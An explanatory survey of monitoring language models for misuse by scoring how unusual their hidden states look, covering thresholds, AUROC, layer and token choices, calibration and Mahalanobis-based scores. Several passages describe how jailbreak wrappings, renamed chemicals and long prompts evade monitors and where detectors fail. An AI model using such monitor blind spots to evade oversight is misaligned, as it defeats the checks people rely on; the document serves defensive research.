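# Detecting misuse of language models from unusual hidden states: scores, thresholds and false alarms

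## Flagging misuse by how unusual a model's hidden states look

Anomaly detection on hidden states is a way to monitor a large language model for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. The monitor starts with a record, from ordinary use, of the model's hidden states, which are the internal numbers it computes. It flags any new prompt or response whose hidden states look unusual compared with that record. The method needs no examples of harmful use, but it relies on the assumption that such use produces hidden states that are rare in ordinary use. How far this is true has to be tested.

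### What the monitor reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The vectors that the model computes at each layer for each token are its hidden states, or activations.

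A language model produces a hidden state for each token at each layer. A 500-token prompt in a model with 32 layers would yield 16,000 of these vectors, so a monitor has to select which to use. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses models whose hidden states each have about 4,096 numbers, and keeps one vector per response, from the last token at a middle or later layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) keeps one vector for every token of the prompt, all from a single middle layer.

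One reason to examine a model's hidden states as well as its text is to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks contain strings of gibberish that a simple text filter can spot, but many are fluent prose that hides the request behind a story or a paraphrase. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) explains that hidden states may keep a trace of the intent when the wording changes.

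Monitoring hidden states also adds little computation, because the model has to compute them anyway in order to answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes them as intermediate computations that are normally "used, then discarded". Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every exchange with a second language model of similar ability could double the running cost. A monitor on hidden states adds only its own small calculation. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) report that a text monitor with 4 billion parameters needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a small classifier attached to the monitored model's hidden states.

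That figure is for a very simple classifier, and some anomaly scores need more computation. A distance that accounts for how every pair of coordinates varies together needs about 17 million multiplications for a vector of 4,096 numbers. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications to process one token, so even this distance adds only about 0.2% to the computation per token.

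The reduction in computation depends on reading the hidden states while the model runs. Guan and colleagues note that replaying finished conversations through another model to obtain hidden states requires a full extra pass. Reduced computation may also be the main benefit of using the original run. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) compares monitors given hidden states from the run that produced a behavior with monitors given only states from other, similar runs. The monitors without the original states recovered most of the performance, and access to the original states gave a modest but consistent gain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports large reductions in computation, but leaves open whether any dangerous condition shows up only inside the model.

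### From hidden states to an alarm

The monitor is a chain of four steps.

1. It copies hidden states at the chosen layer and tokens while the model processes a prompt or writes a response.
2. It turns them into one number, the anomaly score. The score is higher the less the states resemble those of the in-distribution data, meaning the prompts or responses that stand for ordinary use.
3. It compares the score with a threshold, and flags the input if the score is higher.
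4. The operator's software then logs the flagged item, sends it for review or blocks it.

Tehabsim and colleagues write steps two and three compactly. A prompt x has the score s(x; R), where R is the reference data with which the detector compares new inputs. The operator chooses a false-positive budget α, the share of harmless inputs it is prepared to flag, and then scores a separate batch of harmless prompts, the calibration set C. The threshold τ is the score that only a share α of C exceeds, and the detector flags x when s(x; R) > τ. With 200 calibration prompts and a budget of 5%, about ten of the 200 score above τ. Changing R or C can change which prompts the detector flags, even if the model and the scoring formula stay the same.

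The fourth step determines how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. At Anthropic, a classifier that needs little computation screens the hidden states of all traffic to Claude models and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but the user never notices, so the first threshold can be low. Over one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It adds about 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the previous generation, which monitored the text of inputs and outputs.

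Blocking a response on the first alarm is harsher, but it can work. Guan and colleagues tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training through fine-tuning on harmless data. They replaced every flagged response with a refusal. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 50% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts on a test of over-caution rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. The attackers did not try to adapt to the monitor.

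In some fields, a flag is not enough to decide what to do. A request to scan code for vulnerabilities may come from someone defending the code or someone planning a break-in, so Anthropic says it does not intend to block all cybersecurity activity on its model Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes sorting such prompts into those to allow, monitor or block. The output of a hidden-state monitor feeds into the same kind of decision.

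### Learning from harmless data alone

Most hidden-state monitors in use today are supervised probes, small classifiers that learn a boundary between hidden states labelled harmful and those labelled benign. Kramár and colleagues describe training a probe by running labelled prompts through the model, storing the hidden states, and adjusting the probe's weights until its output matches the labels as closely as possible.

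To build a one-class detector, the developer uses only benign examples. The developer fits a description of their hidden states, which might be as simple as an average and a spread, and the score measures how far a new input departs from that description. A supervised probe uses the same hidden states and also applies a threshold to its score. A high score from the probe means that the input resembles the harmful examples, while a high score from a one-class detector means only that it does not resemble the benign ones.

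The argument for training a detector without harmful examples is that such examples go out of date. Chen and colleagues point to new jailbreaks, unlabelled harmful behaviors, and inputs from domains missing from the detector's training data. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, in slides for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, call language-model safety a "cat & mouse game" of failures and patches, and propose modelling safe use instead.

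There is good evidence that the gaps are real. After Anthropic deployed its first generation of text classifiers, testers got past them by having the model replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocuous ones such as "food flavorings", and by scattering a harmful question through a codebase for the model to reassemble. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that having Claude rate each conversation for possible harm right after responding has, since June 2026, exposed large-scale misuse in live traffic that Anthropic's other methods had missed. This shows that a company with extensive labelled data and several layers of monitoring can overlook large-scale misuse. It does not show that an anomaly score would have caught the same users, because self-rating is not anomaly detection.

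A one-class detector also depends on its data, because it needs benign examples that cover ordinary use. Chen and colleagues warn that harmless inputs from a thinly covered region may score high whatever their content. They argue that the supervised probe has this problem too and must also keep up with attackers. The probe is clearly more accurate, though, on familiar kinds of harm.

### Measuring a detector

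Suppose five benign prompts have anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, and three harmful ones have scores of 3.5, 5 and 10. With a threshold of 4.5, the monitor flags one benign prompt (the 9) and two harmful ones (the 5 and the 10).

The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the monitor flags, here 1/5. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful inputs that it flags, here 2/3. Moving the threshold trades one against the other:

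| Threshold | Benign scores flagged | False-positive rate | Harmful scores flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4, 9 | 2/5 | 3.5, 5, 10 | 3/3 |
| 4.5 | 9 | 1/5 | 5, 10 | 2/3 |
| 9.5 | none | 0/5 | 10 | 1/3 |

If these five benign prompts were the calibration set, a threshold of 4.5 would keep to a false-positive budget of 20%. The monitor might flag a larger or smaller share of new benign prompts, and that share is the realized false-positive rate.

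AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate harmful inputs from benign ones without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counted as half. The three harmful and five benign inputs in the example form 15 pairs. The harmful score of 3.5 is higher than three benign scores, the 5 is higher than four and the 10 is higher than all five, so the AUROC is 12/15, or 0.8. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

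Researchers like AUROC because it lets them compare detectors without having to agree on a threshold. It can mislead when used to judge a deployed monitor, because it averages over every possible threshold, including those that would flag half of all harmless traffic. An operator whose users are nearly all harmless can only use strict thresholds. Tehabsim and colleagues found that some detectors with a high AUROC missed most attacks of a particular type at strict thresholds, and they recommend reporting the detection rate for each type of attack at a stated, low false-positive rate. In their own experiments, they limited the false-positive rate to 5%, for comparison with earlier work, and to 1%, which is closer to real use.

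AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate can rank detectors in opposite orders. Chen and colleagues tested several one-class detectors on the model Ministral 8B. Their own method reached an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.829 for an older technique, the one-class support vector machine. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, the support vector machine caught 69.4% of harmful cases and their method caught 67.5%.

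### From image classifiers to language models

The idea came to language models from computer vision. An image classifier assigns every picture to one of its classes, often with great confidence, even when the picture belongs to none of them. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the classifier's hidden features instead of its confidence to detect such pictures. They computed the average feature vector of each class and a single measure of spread for all classes together. They then scored each new image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which measures distance in each direction relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. In one test, with the threshold set so that 95% of normal images passed, their method caught 90.9% of the images that belonged to none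 of the classes, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method.

Four years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried a version of this on requests to a language model, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had two sets of conversations from paid crowdworkers. In the helpfulness set, the workers asked a model for help with ordinary text tasks. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful answers, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery. Bai and colleagues took one vector of activations per prompt and fitted a mean and a covariance matrix (a table of how the coordinates vary together) to the helpfulness data alone. They scored prompts with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that subtracts a simpler distance that treats each coordinate separately. They then measured how well this score distinguished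 between unseen prompts from the two sets, at different layers of models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

Detection worked better in larger models, and in the large models it worked best at the middle layers. The highest AUROC was about 0.85, meaning that a random prompt from the harmful set scored as more unusual than a random helpful one about 85% of the time. The adjusted score outperformed the standard Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size.

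They next trained a linear classifier on the same activations to separate the full helpfulness data from copies of just ten harmful prompts, which in effect made the detector a supervised probe. AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model rose to 0.94. The 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86, about the same as the best one-class result from a model 4,000 times its size.

Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the one-class score can detect anything unlike the helpfulness data, including harmful requests, but that this breadth comes with clearly lower performance on harmful requests. They thought it might suit a system meant to answer only a narrow range of queries, such as a coding assistant that should stay off other subjects, since the operator of such a system wants to turn away unusual requests.

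The experiment is weaker evidence about detecting misuse than its AUROC of 0.85 may suggest. The two sets of prompts came from workers with different instructions, so they probably differed in tone and subject as well as in harm, and all of these differences would help a score that responds to any difference to separate them. The AUROC also does not show how many harmful prompts the score would have caught at a false-positive rate that a public service could tolerate.

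Google and Anthropic have both put supervised probes into production. One-class detection has stayed mostly in research papers, and Chen and colleagues still call it underexplored for modern language models. They attribute this to the size of the hidden-state vectors, because anomaly detection has tended to work poorly in thousands of dimensions.

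## Which hidden states are read, and how the text is generated

To compute an anomaly score, a monitor's developer has to choose a layer, one or more tokens, and a way to combine their hidden states. The developer also needs benign text to fit the detector and set its threshold. If the monitor reads responses, the developer has to decide how the model generates that text. All of these choices change the score's inputs, so a threshold from one setup may not hold in another. Most measurements of these effects come from supervised probes.

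### The layer

There is no agreed default layer to read. Bai and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues favored middle layers, while *False Sense of Security* (2025) mainly uses the last layer, which is common practice. Chen and colleagues chose layers between the middle and the last, such as layer 25 of the 32 in LLaMA3-8B. They reason that features relevant to safety have formed by that point, but the hidden state has not yet narrowed towards the choice of the next word.

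A one-class detector fitted only on benign data still depends on harmful examples if the developer tries every layer and keeps the one that best separates harmful from benign prompts. The reported accuracy may then be too high for kinds of misuse not included in those examples. Chen and colleagues avoided this by not tuning their layers on detection results.

The same layer number can refer to different layers in different papers. *TERM* (2026), which compares several monitoring signals during jailbreaks, counts layers from one, while Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, counts from zero.

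### The token

A hidden state depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the last prompt token is the first whose hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. Many monitors read only the hidden state at that token.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested how well probes that read the last token detect a harmful request when a jailbreak surrounds it with other text. Doda took probes for three models, trained on plain harmful and benign prompts, and applied them to new harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates such as role play. The wrapping lowered the detection rate from 95.0% to 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.6% to 86.9% on Mistral-7B and from 95.0% to 63.6% on OLMo3-7B. Doda could locate the original request in 279 of the missed jailbreaks. The same probe flagged all 279 when applied to the tokens of the request, so the hidden states still contained evidence that no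 longer showed at the last token.

The hidden state at a single token is also sensitive to small errors in the text. *Latent Undertow* (2026) introduced ordinary typing errors into prompts for three models and found that the hidden state at the error rotated by 43 to 56 degrees. The effect faded quickly over the following tokens. An error early in a prompt should therefore have little effect on a monitor that reads the last token, but an error in the last word could have a large effect.

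The first response token adds only the response's first word to the information in the prompt. That word can hint at a refusal, but a model can open politely and refuse later, or start to refuse and then comply. None of the studies in this section tests this position on its own.

Chen and colleagues read the last response token, which comes after the whole answer but can have a noisy state. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which looks for false statements rather than misuse, reports that repetition and drifting text near the end of a response often corrupt the final state, so it reads the last token of the first sentence instead. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) re-inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a response. As responses grew longer, the states at this marker separated harmful from benign text more and more clearly, while the states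 at the last generated token stayed mixed together. A one-class detector using this method would need the same marker inserted into its benign data, because ordinary conversations do not have one there.

### Combining tokens

A monitor that reads every token must combine the token scores into one. Averaging is the simplest way, but it dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 500 tokens makes up less than 0.06% of the tokens averaged. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) raises the same concern about averages over jailbreak prompts. Taking the highest score of any token avoids the dilution, but one odd token in a harmless prompt can then raise an alarm.

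Kramár and colleagues measured both problems with probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes in the table and set their thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attack prompts missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
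| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average in any 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single tokens, summed over several learned scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The highest of many scores tends to rise with the number of tokens, even if every token is harmless. A threshold set on short prompts is therefore too low for long ones. This also applies to anomaly scores, so the calibration set has to contain prompts as long as those in real traffic. Averaging scores over short windows and taking the highest average was the best compromise in this test.

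Doda's experiment shows the same weakness on short text. Taking the probe's highest score over all prompt tokens flagged 100% of the jailbreaks, but also 100% of the prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Doda then tried scoring the order in which states occur. The method compresses each state to 64 numbers and fits one hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence as moves between a few unobserved conditions, to harmful prompts and another to benign ones. For a prompt of T tokens, the score is

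(1/T) × [log p(states | harmful) − log p(states | benign)].

This caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts, while the last-token probe flagged 23% to 36% of them. Doda presents it as a diagnosis rather than a finished monitor, and leaves to later work tests with jailbreaks of controlled length. Doda did not try a one-class version, which would have to use the benign model alone.

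Guan and colleagues found that the best way to combine a response's tokens depends on whether the monitor runs after the response is complete or while the model is still writing. On complete responses, averaging all tokens gave the highest AUROC of their four probes, 0.982, compared with 0.971 for the highest-scoring 16-token window. When the monitor had to raise alarms during writing, the window probe caught 91.3% of harmful responses and flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while a probe on the latest token caught 61.8% and flagged 14.5%. Even a probe with a high AUROC can miss every attack at a strict threshold, as a mean-pooled probe with an AUROC of 0.92 did at its strictest threshold in Gao's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents.

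The order of averaging and scoring also matters for an anomaly score. Suppose the benign average is 0 and two tokens have states of +3 and −3 along some direction. Averaging the states first gives 0, which looks ordinary. Scoring each token by its distance from the benign average and then averaging the scores gives 3. Descriptions of linear probes often leave the order out because both orders give the same result, but a description of an anomaly detector has to include it.

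### Before or after the model answers

A monitor that reads only the prompt can act before the model has written anything, but it cannot determine whether the model would have complied. *TERM*, for example, counts a prompt as positive if it comes from a jailbreak dataset, whether or not the answer is unsafe. The detection rate therefore measures how many attempts the monitor flags, including those the model would have refused.

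A response monitor can use evidence of what the model actually did, but some of the harmful text may already exist by the time it raises an alarm. An operator can hold back the answer until the check is complete, though this delays the response. Refusals also complicate one-class detection. If the benign data contain few refusals, a refusal may look unusual and the monitor would flag attacks that had already failed, but if the data contain many, failed attacks may look ordinary. Either behavior could suit an operator, depending on whether it wants to find people who attempt misuse or only answers that help them.

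### Following the response as the model writes it

In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) track the hidden states token by token during generation. They argue that a jailbreak can hide its purpose in the prompt, but that the purpose becomes apparent once the model starts writing specific instructions. In their measurements, the states of jailbreak prompts often overlapped with benign ones at the end of the prompt, then drifted towards the harmful region during the answer. The drift began almost at once in Vicuna-7B and took more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B.

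TrajGuard builds two reference regions from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, so it is not a one-class detector, although it trains no new model.

1. At each of eight layers, it averages the hidden states of the last three tokens and projects the result onto 64 directions found by principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
2. It computes the Mahalanobis distance to the center of the benign region, d_B, and to the center of the malicious region, d_M. The score for the layer is d_B − d_M, which rises as the state moves away from benign text and towards harmful text.
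3. It smooths these scores over eight tokens, discarding outliers, and averages them over the eight layers to get r. A running score then carries over most of its previous value: p(new) = 0.2 × r + 0.8 × p(old).
4. If p stays at or above the threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses and a language model judges whether the text so far is safe. In the main tests the monitored model does this itself. A verdict of "safe" resets p to zero, and a verdict of "unsafe" ends the response.

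To choose the layers, Liu and colleagues draw a boundary around the malicious region at each layer, wide enough to hold 90% of the malicious instructions. They then push the states of separate jailbreak examples in random directions and measure how far each must move to get outside. They choose the eight layers with the smallest median distance, arguing that these are the most sensitive. But a jailbreak that starts outside the malicious region needs no push, so the ranking can favor layers where jailbreaks do not resemble harmful instructions.

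Liu and colleagues tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models. With their defense, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B. They report this as a 95% defense rate, but about a third of the attacks failed without any defense. Most alarms came 18 to 33 tokens into the response. Alarms for DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, came after about 86 tokens.

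The low number of false alarms depends heavily on the judge. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of benign scores, aiming for at most 0.5% false alarms. On Vicuna-7B, the false-positive rate rose by 1.0 percentage point over the undefended model with the judge, and by 18.4 points when they removed the judge and used the hidden states alone. The increase without the judge was probably so far above 0.5% for two reasons. Every token in a response gets a new score, so 0.5% of scores can be spread over far more than 0.5% of responses. Also, 250 of the 450 benign test prompts came from XSTest, where TrajGuard called the judge 0.47 times per prompt, compared with only 0.06 times for Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

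The paper's main false-positive figure, 1.5%, is the increase over the undefended model's rate of 37.0% on XSTest. The test without the judge measured false alarms and delay but not detection, so it is unclear how many attacks the system would catch from hidden states alone. Liu and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows the system could try to manipulate the hidden states to avoid detection.

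### Who wrote the calibration responses

If the distribution of benign scores shifts, a fixed threshold gives a different false-positive rate, even when harmful inputs still score higher than benign ones. The calibration responses should therefore come from the monitored model, running as it will in deployment. Responses from a person or another model contain word choices that the monitored model would rarely make, and each one affects the hidden states of every later token.

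*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found, in 1,000 pairs on each of two models, that a model's hidden states moved away from the benign average when its response began with text it had not written. An attacker can supply such an opening. A developer who calibrates on a ready-made set of conversations also does so, unintentionally, and would risk setting the threshold too high.

The mismatch may affect the ranking of inputs less than it affects the threshold. Guan and colleagues trained their probes on responses from an existing dataset and tested them on responses written by Qwen2.5-32B, and AUROC was still between 0.965 and 0.982. They set the thresholds on the model's own responses, so the test does not show how thresholds set on the dataset's responses would have performed. Even so, thresholds meant to give a 5% false-positive rate gave 10.4% to 19.0% on new responses. They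 had only 51 safe responses for calibration, and caution that the actual rate can miss its target with so small a set.

Gao cites *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* by Kirch and colleagues (2025), which directly tests supervised probes on this kind of mismatch. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compare anomaly scores for a model's own responses with scores for someone else's, so the size of the effect on anomaly scores remains an open question.

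### Generation settings

None of these studies measures how changing one generation setting affects the number of benign inputs that a fixed threshold flags. The likely effects can be inferred from how a transformer works and from some indirect evidence.

The system prompt is the operator's standing instruction, which usually comes before the user's first message. The hidden states of every later token can depend on it, so a new system prompt can shift hidden states throughout a conversation. A detector fitted without a system prompt might score every deployed conversation as slightly unusual. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a related result: hidden-state directions for the same concept agreed far less across differently worded prompts than across different examples with the same wording.

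A chat template adds the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and so determines what "last prompt token" means. *Latent Undertow* reads the last token of the user's turn. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reads the last token of the whole formatted prompt, which may be a marker. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reads a position after the assistant marker and notes that this position varies between templates. There is no reason to expect a detector fitted on the state at a punctuation mark to work on the state at a marker.

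Temperature controls how often the model picks less probable words. It does not change the hidden states of the prompt, so in a single exchange it does not affect a monitor that reads only the prompt. A higher temperature produces rarer wording in responses, which would probably raise anomaly scores and cause more false alarms. Gao ran agents at a temperature of 0.7 but did not test other values.

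Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has essentially one response. With sampling, the same prompt can lead to many responses, some of which will score higher than others. *TERM* and TrajGuard use greedy decoding, so their benign scores may vary less than those of a service that samples. A threshold set near the top of their range would then be too low for that service. Gao's results suggest how much chance can matter. The detection rate of a monitor that combined hidden states with the text ranged from 0% to 96% across ten random seeds, at a budget of 10% and with a threshold set separately for each seed. Part of that spread comes from the labels, since a new seed also changes which attacks succeed.

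*TERM* limits responses to 32 tokens, TrajGuard's tests to about 128 and Gao's to 512. A 32-token limit would end most DeepInception responses well before TrajGuard typically detects them. If a monitor reads the last token, a limit can also make that token fall mid-sentence, whereas the calibration responses ended with complete sentences.

Reasoning mode makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. In these steps, the model may discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it, or discuss safety rules in response to a harmless request. The hidden states could therefore look unusual during the reasoning but not during the answer, and a monitor that averages over all tokens would mostly measure the reasoning. Turning the mode on often changes the chat template too, so even a monitor that reads only the prompt may need a new threshold. None of the studies compares scores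 with the mode on and off.

### When the model changes

Operators also update the model. Duan trained linear probes on hidden states at the last prompt token in two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes. The probes covered four tasks, including detecting harmful prompts and personal data. Duan counted a probe as badly affected if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

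Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, rarely caused a fall that large (1.9% of 840 comparisons). Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, caused such a fall in 43% of comparisons, and LoRA on a quantized model did so in 54%. Across all the updates, the harmfulness probes' detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. In a smaller check, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes on responses and by 0.03 for probes on prompts.

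Most of the information was still in the updated models' hidden states, but it was encoded differently. Probes retrained on these models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of a model, and fitted a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. In a targeted test, this map repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

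Duan did not test anomaly scores, and they may be more fragile. A linear probe's score changes only when an update moves the hidden states along the probe's direction, but the distance from the benign average can grow with movement in any direction, so an update could make ordinary prompts look unusual. If benign and harmful scores rose together, AUROC might not change, even though the old threshold could flag far more harmless traffic. To fix this, the developer should only need to run the benign data through the updated model, refit the detector and set a new threshold, without collecting any harmful examples.

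### What a report has to state

Gao lists the values fixed before each phase of the AgentDojo test, and *TERM* gives details down to numerical precision and batch size. For other people to reproduce a threshold, a report needs to state:

- the exact model version, any fine-tuning or added weights, and the numerical precision
- the layer, whether numbering starts at zero or one, and how the developer chose it
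- the token position, described by its place in the chat template
- how the monitor combines tokens and layers, including window lengths and whether it scores before or after averaging
- the full system prompt and chat template
- who or what wrote the responses used for fitting and for calibration
- greedy or sampled decoding, with the temperature, any other sampling limits, the random seeds and the number of responses per prompt
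- the length limit, and what happens to responses that reach it
- whether reasoning mode is on, and whether the monitor reads the reasoning
- the source, size and range of lengths of the calibration set
- the threshold itself, whether its percentile counts tokens or whole responses, and whether a score equal to it raises an alarm

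## Scores based on distance, density and angle

Once the developer has chosen the layer, the tokens and how to combine their hidden states, the monitor has one vector for each prompt or response. An anomaly score can measure how far this vector lies from the benign ones, how densely benign vectors surround it, or in which direction it points.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose the developer has collected n benign vectors, h₁ to hₙ, each with d numbers. The fit consists of their mean and their covariance matrix:

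μ = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

Σ = [(h₁ − μ)(h₁ − μ)ᵀ + … + (hₙ − μ)(hₙ − μ)ᵀ] / n

Σ has d rows and d columns. The entries on its diagonal are the variances of the d coordinates, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector h is

D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ shrinks deviations in directions where the benign data vary a lot, and magnifies them where the data vary little.

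If two independent coordinates have a mean of zero and variances of 100 and 1, the point (10, 0) has D² = 10²/100 + 0²/1 = 1, so its Mahalanobis distance D is 1. The point (0, 4) has D² = 0²/100 + 4²/1 = 16, so its Mahalanobis distance is 4. The first point is farther from the mean in ordinary distance, at 10 compared with 4. But if the data are Gaussian (bell-shaped), about a third of benign points lie at least 10 from the mean along the first axis, and fewer than one in 10,000 lie at least 4 from it along the second.

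The same arithmetic works for correlated coordinates. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite the squared distance as a sum over the principal directions of the covariance matrix, which are uncorrelated with each other:

D² = l₁²/λ₁ + … + l_d²/λ_d

Here l is how far the vector deviates along a direction, and λ is the benign variance along it. Many papers, including this one, leave out the square root and call D² the Mahalanobis distance. That changes the threshold but not the ranking of inputs.

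For Gaussian data, D² also measures density. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) notes that the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density is D²/2 plus a constant, so density falls as distance grows.

The covariance matrix is hard to estimate because it has about 8.4 million distinct entries when each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. With 200 benign prompts, the data vary in at most 199 directions, and the estimated variance in the other 3,897 is zero. The matrix then has no inverse, so computing D would require dividing by zero for almost any new prompt, harmful or not.

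Collecting more prompts than dimensions only partly solves this. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the developer fits Σ on 10,000 prompts. Random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variances will range from about 0.13 to 2.7, so the distance gives too much weight to directions whose variance is underestimated. The fitting prompts would have an average D² of about 4,096, but new benign prompts would average about 6,900. A threshold set on the fitting prompts would flag nearly every new benign prompt, which is one reason to use a separate calibration set.

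Regularisation limits the damage. A common form mixes the estimate with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction:

Σ′ = (1 − γ)Σ + γvI

Here v is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose v is 1, but one direction has an estimated variance of only 0.01. A deviation of 1 along that direction adds 100 to D². With γ = 0.1 the variance becomes 0.109, and the same deviation adds about 9. At γ = 1 the score is ordinary distance, rescaled. The developer can choose γ by checking how well the Gaussian fits held-out benign data, which requires no harmful examples. The developer can instead keep only the directions in which the benign data vary most.

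### How high dimension hides a signal

A second difficulty remains even with a perfect estimate of Σ, because D² still varies among benign hidden states. Suppose these states are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and the developer knows their mean and covariance exactly. D² is then the sum of 4,096 independent squared standard normal variables, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so it has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90.

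Suppose that harmful prompts differ from benign ones by three standard deviations along one direction and are otherwise the same. The shift adds 9 to the average D², which is a tenth of the score's standard deviation. AUROC would be about 0.53, and a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 1.3% of the harmful prompts. If the developer knew the direction and scored only the squared deviation along it, AUROC would be about 0.97, and a threshold with the same false-positive rate would catch about 66%.

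A shift spread over many directions is much easier to detect. A shift of one standard deviation in each of 400 directions adds 400 to D², which is more than four standard deviations of the score. The Mahalanobis distance therefore suits harmful prompts that differ from benign ones in many ways at once. It works poorly when harm shows up in only a few directions, because it weights all directions equally after dividing by the variance.

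Ren, Fort and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 1,024 dimensions. Their ordinary data came from two classes, centered at −1 and +1 in the first dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their unusual points were centered at −3 and +3, eight standard deviations from the nearest class. The classes and the unusual points had the same distribution in the other 1,023 dimensions. The first coordinate alone separates the ordinary points from the unusual ones completely, but the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.83.

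They found a similar pattern in the features of an image classifier. Pictures from an unfamiliar dataset differed from familiar ones mainly in the 120 directions of greatest variance. The two groups looked alike in the remaining directions, but those directions contributed a large part of the total score, which limited AUROC to 0.75.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The remedy that Ren, Fort and colleagues propose is to subtract a second distance. In their setting, the ordinary data have class labels. They fit one mean for each class k with a shared covariance matrix, and a background Gaussian to all the data with the labels ignored. The relative distance is

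RMD_k(h) = D_k²(h) − D₀²(h)

where D₀ is the distance to the background. The anomaly score is the smallest RMD_k over the classes. In a direction that has nothing to do with class, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their contributions cancel. This raised AUROC in the simulation from 0.83 to 1.00, and from 0.75 to 0.81 on the image features.

They also tested the distances on text, using features from BERT, an early language model, to detect requests to a virtual assistant that fell outside its supported tasks. The relative distance raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.92. After they fine-tuned BERT on the supported tasks, both distances reached about 0.98. They suggest that fine-tuning removes much of the irrelevant variation.

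A misuse monitor usually has no class labels. If its developer fitted both Gaussians to the same unlabelled benign data in the same way, the difference would be zero for every input, so the developer has to fit the background Gaussian differently. Bai and colleagues used the same data for it but ignored the correlations between coordinates. Ren, Luo and colleagues fitted it to broad web text instead. They used a model that summarizes BBC news articles, and averaged its final-layer hidden states over each input. The standard distance detected articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with an AUROC of 0.65, and the relative distance with 0.83. Both detected casual dialogues easily, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.999.

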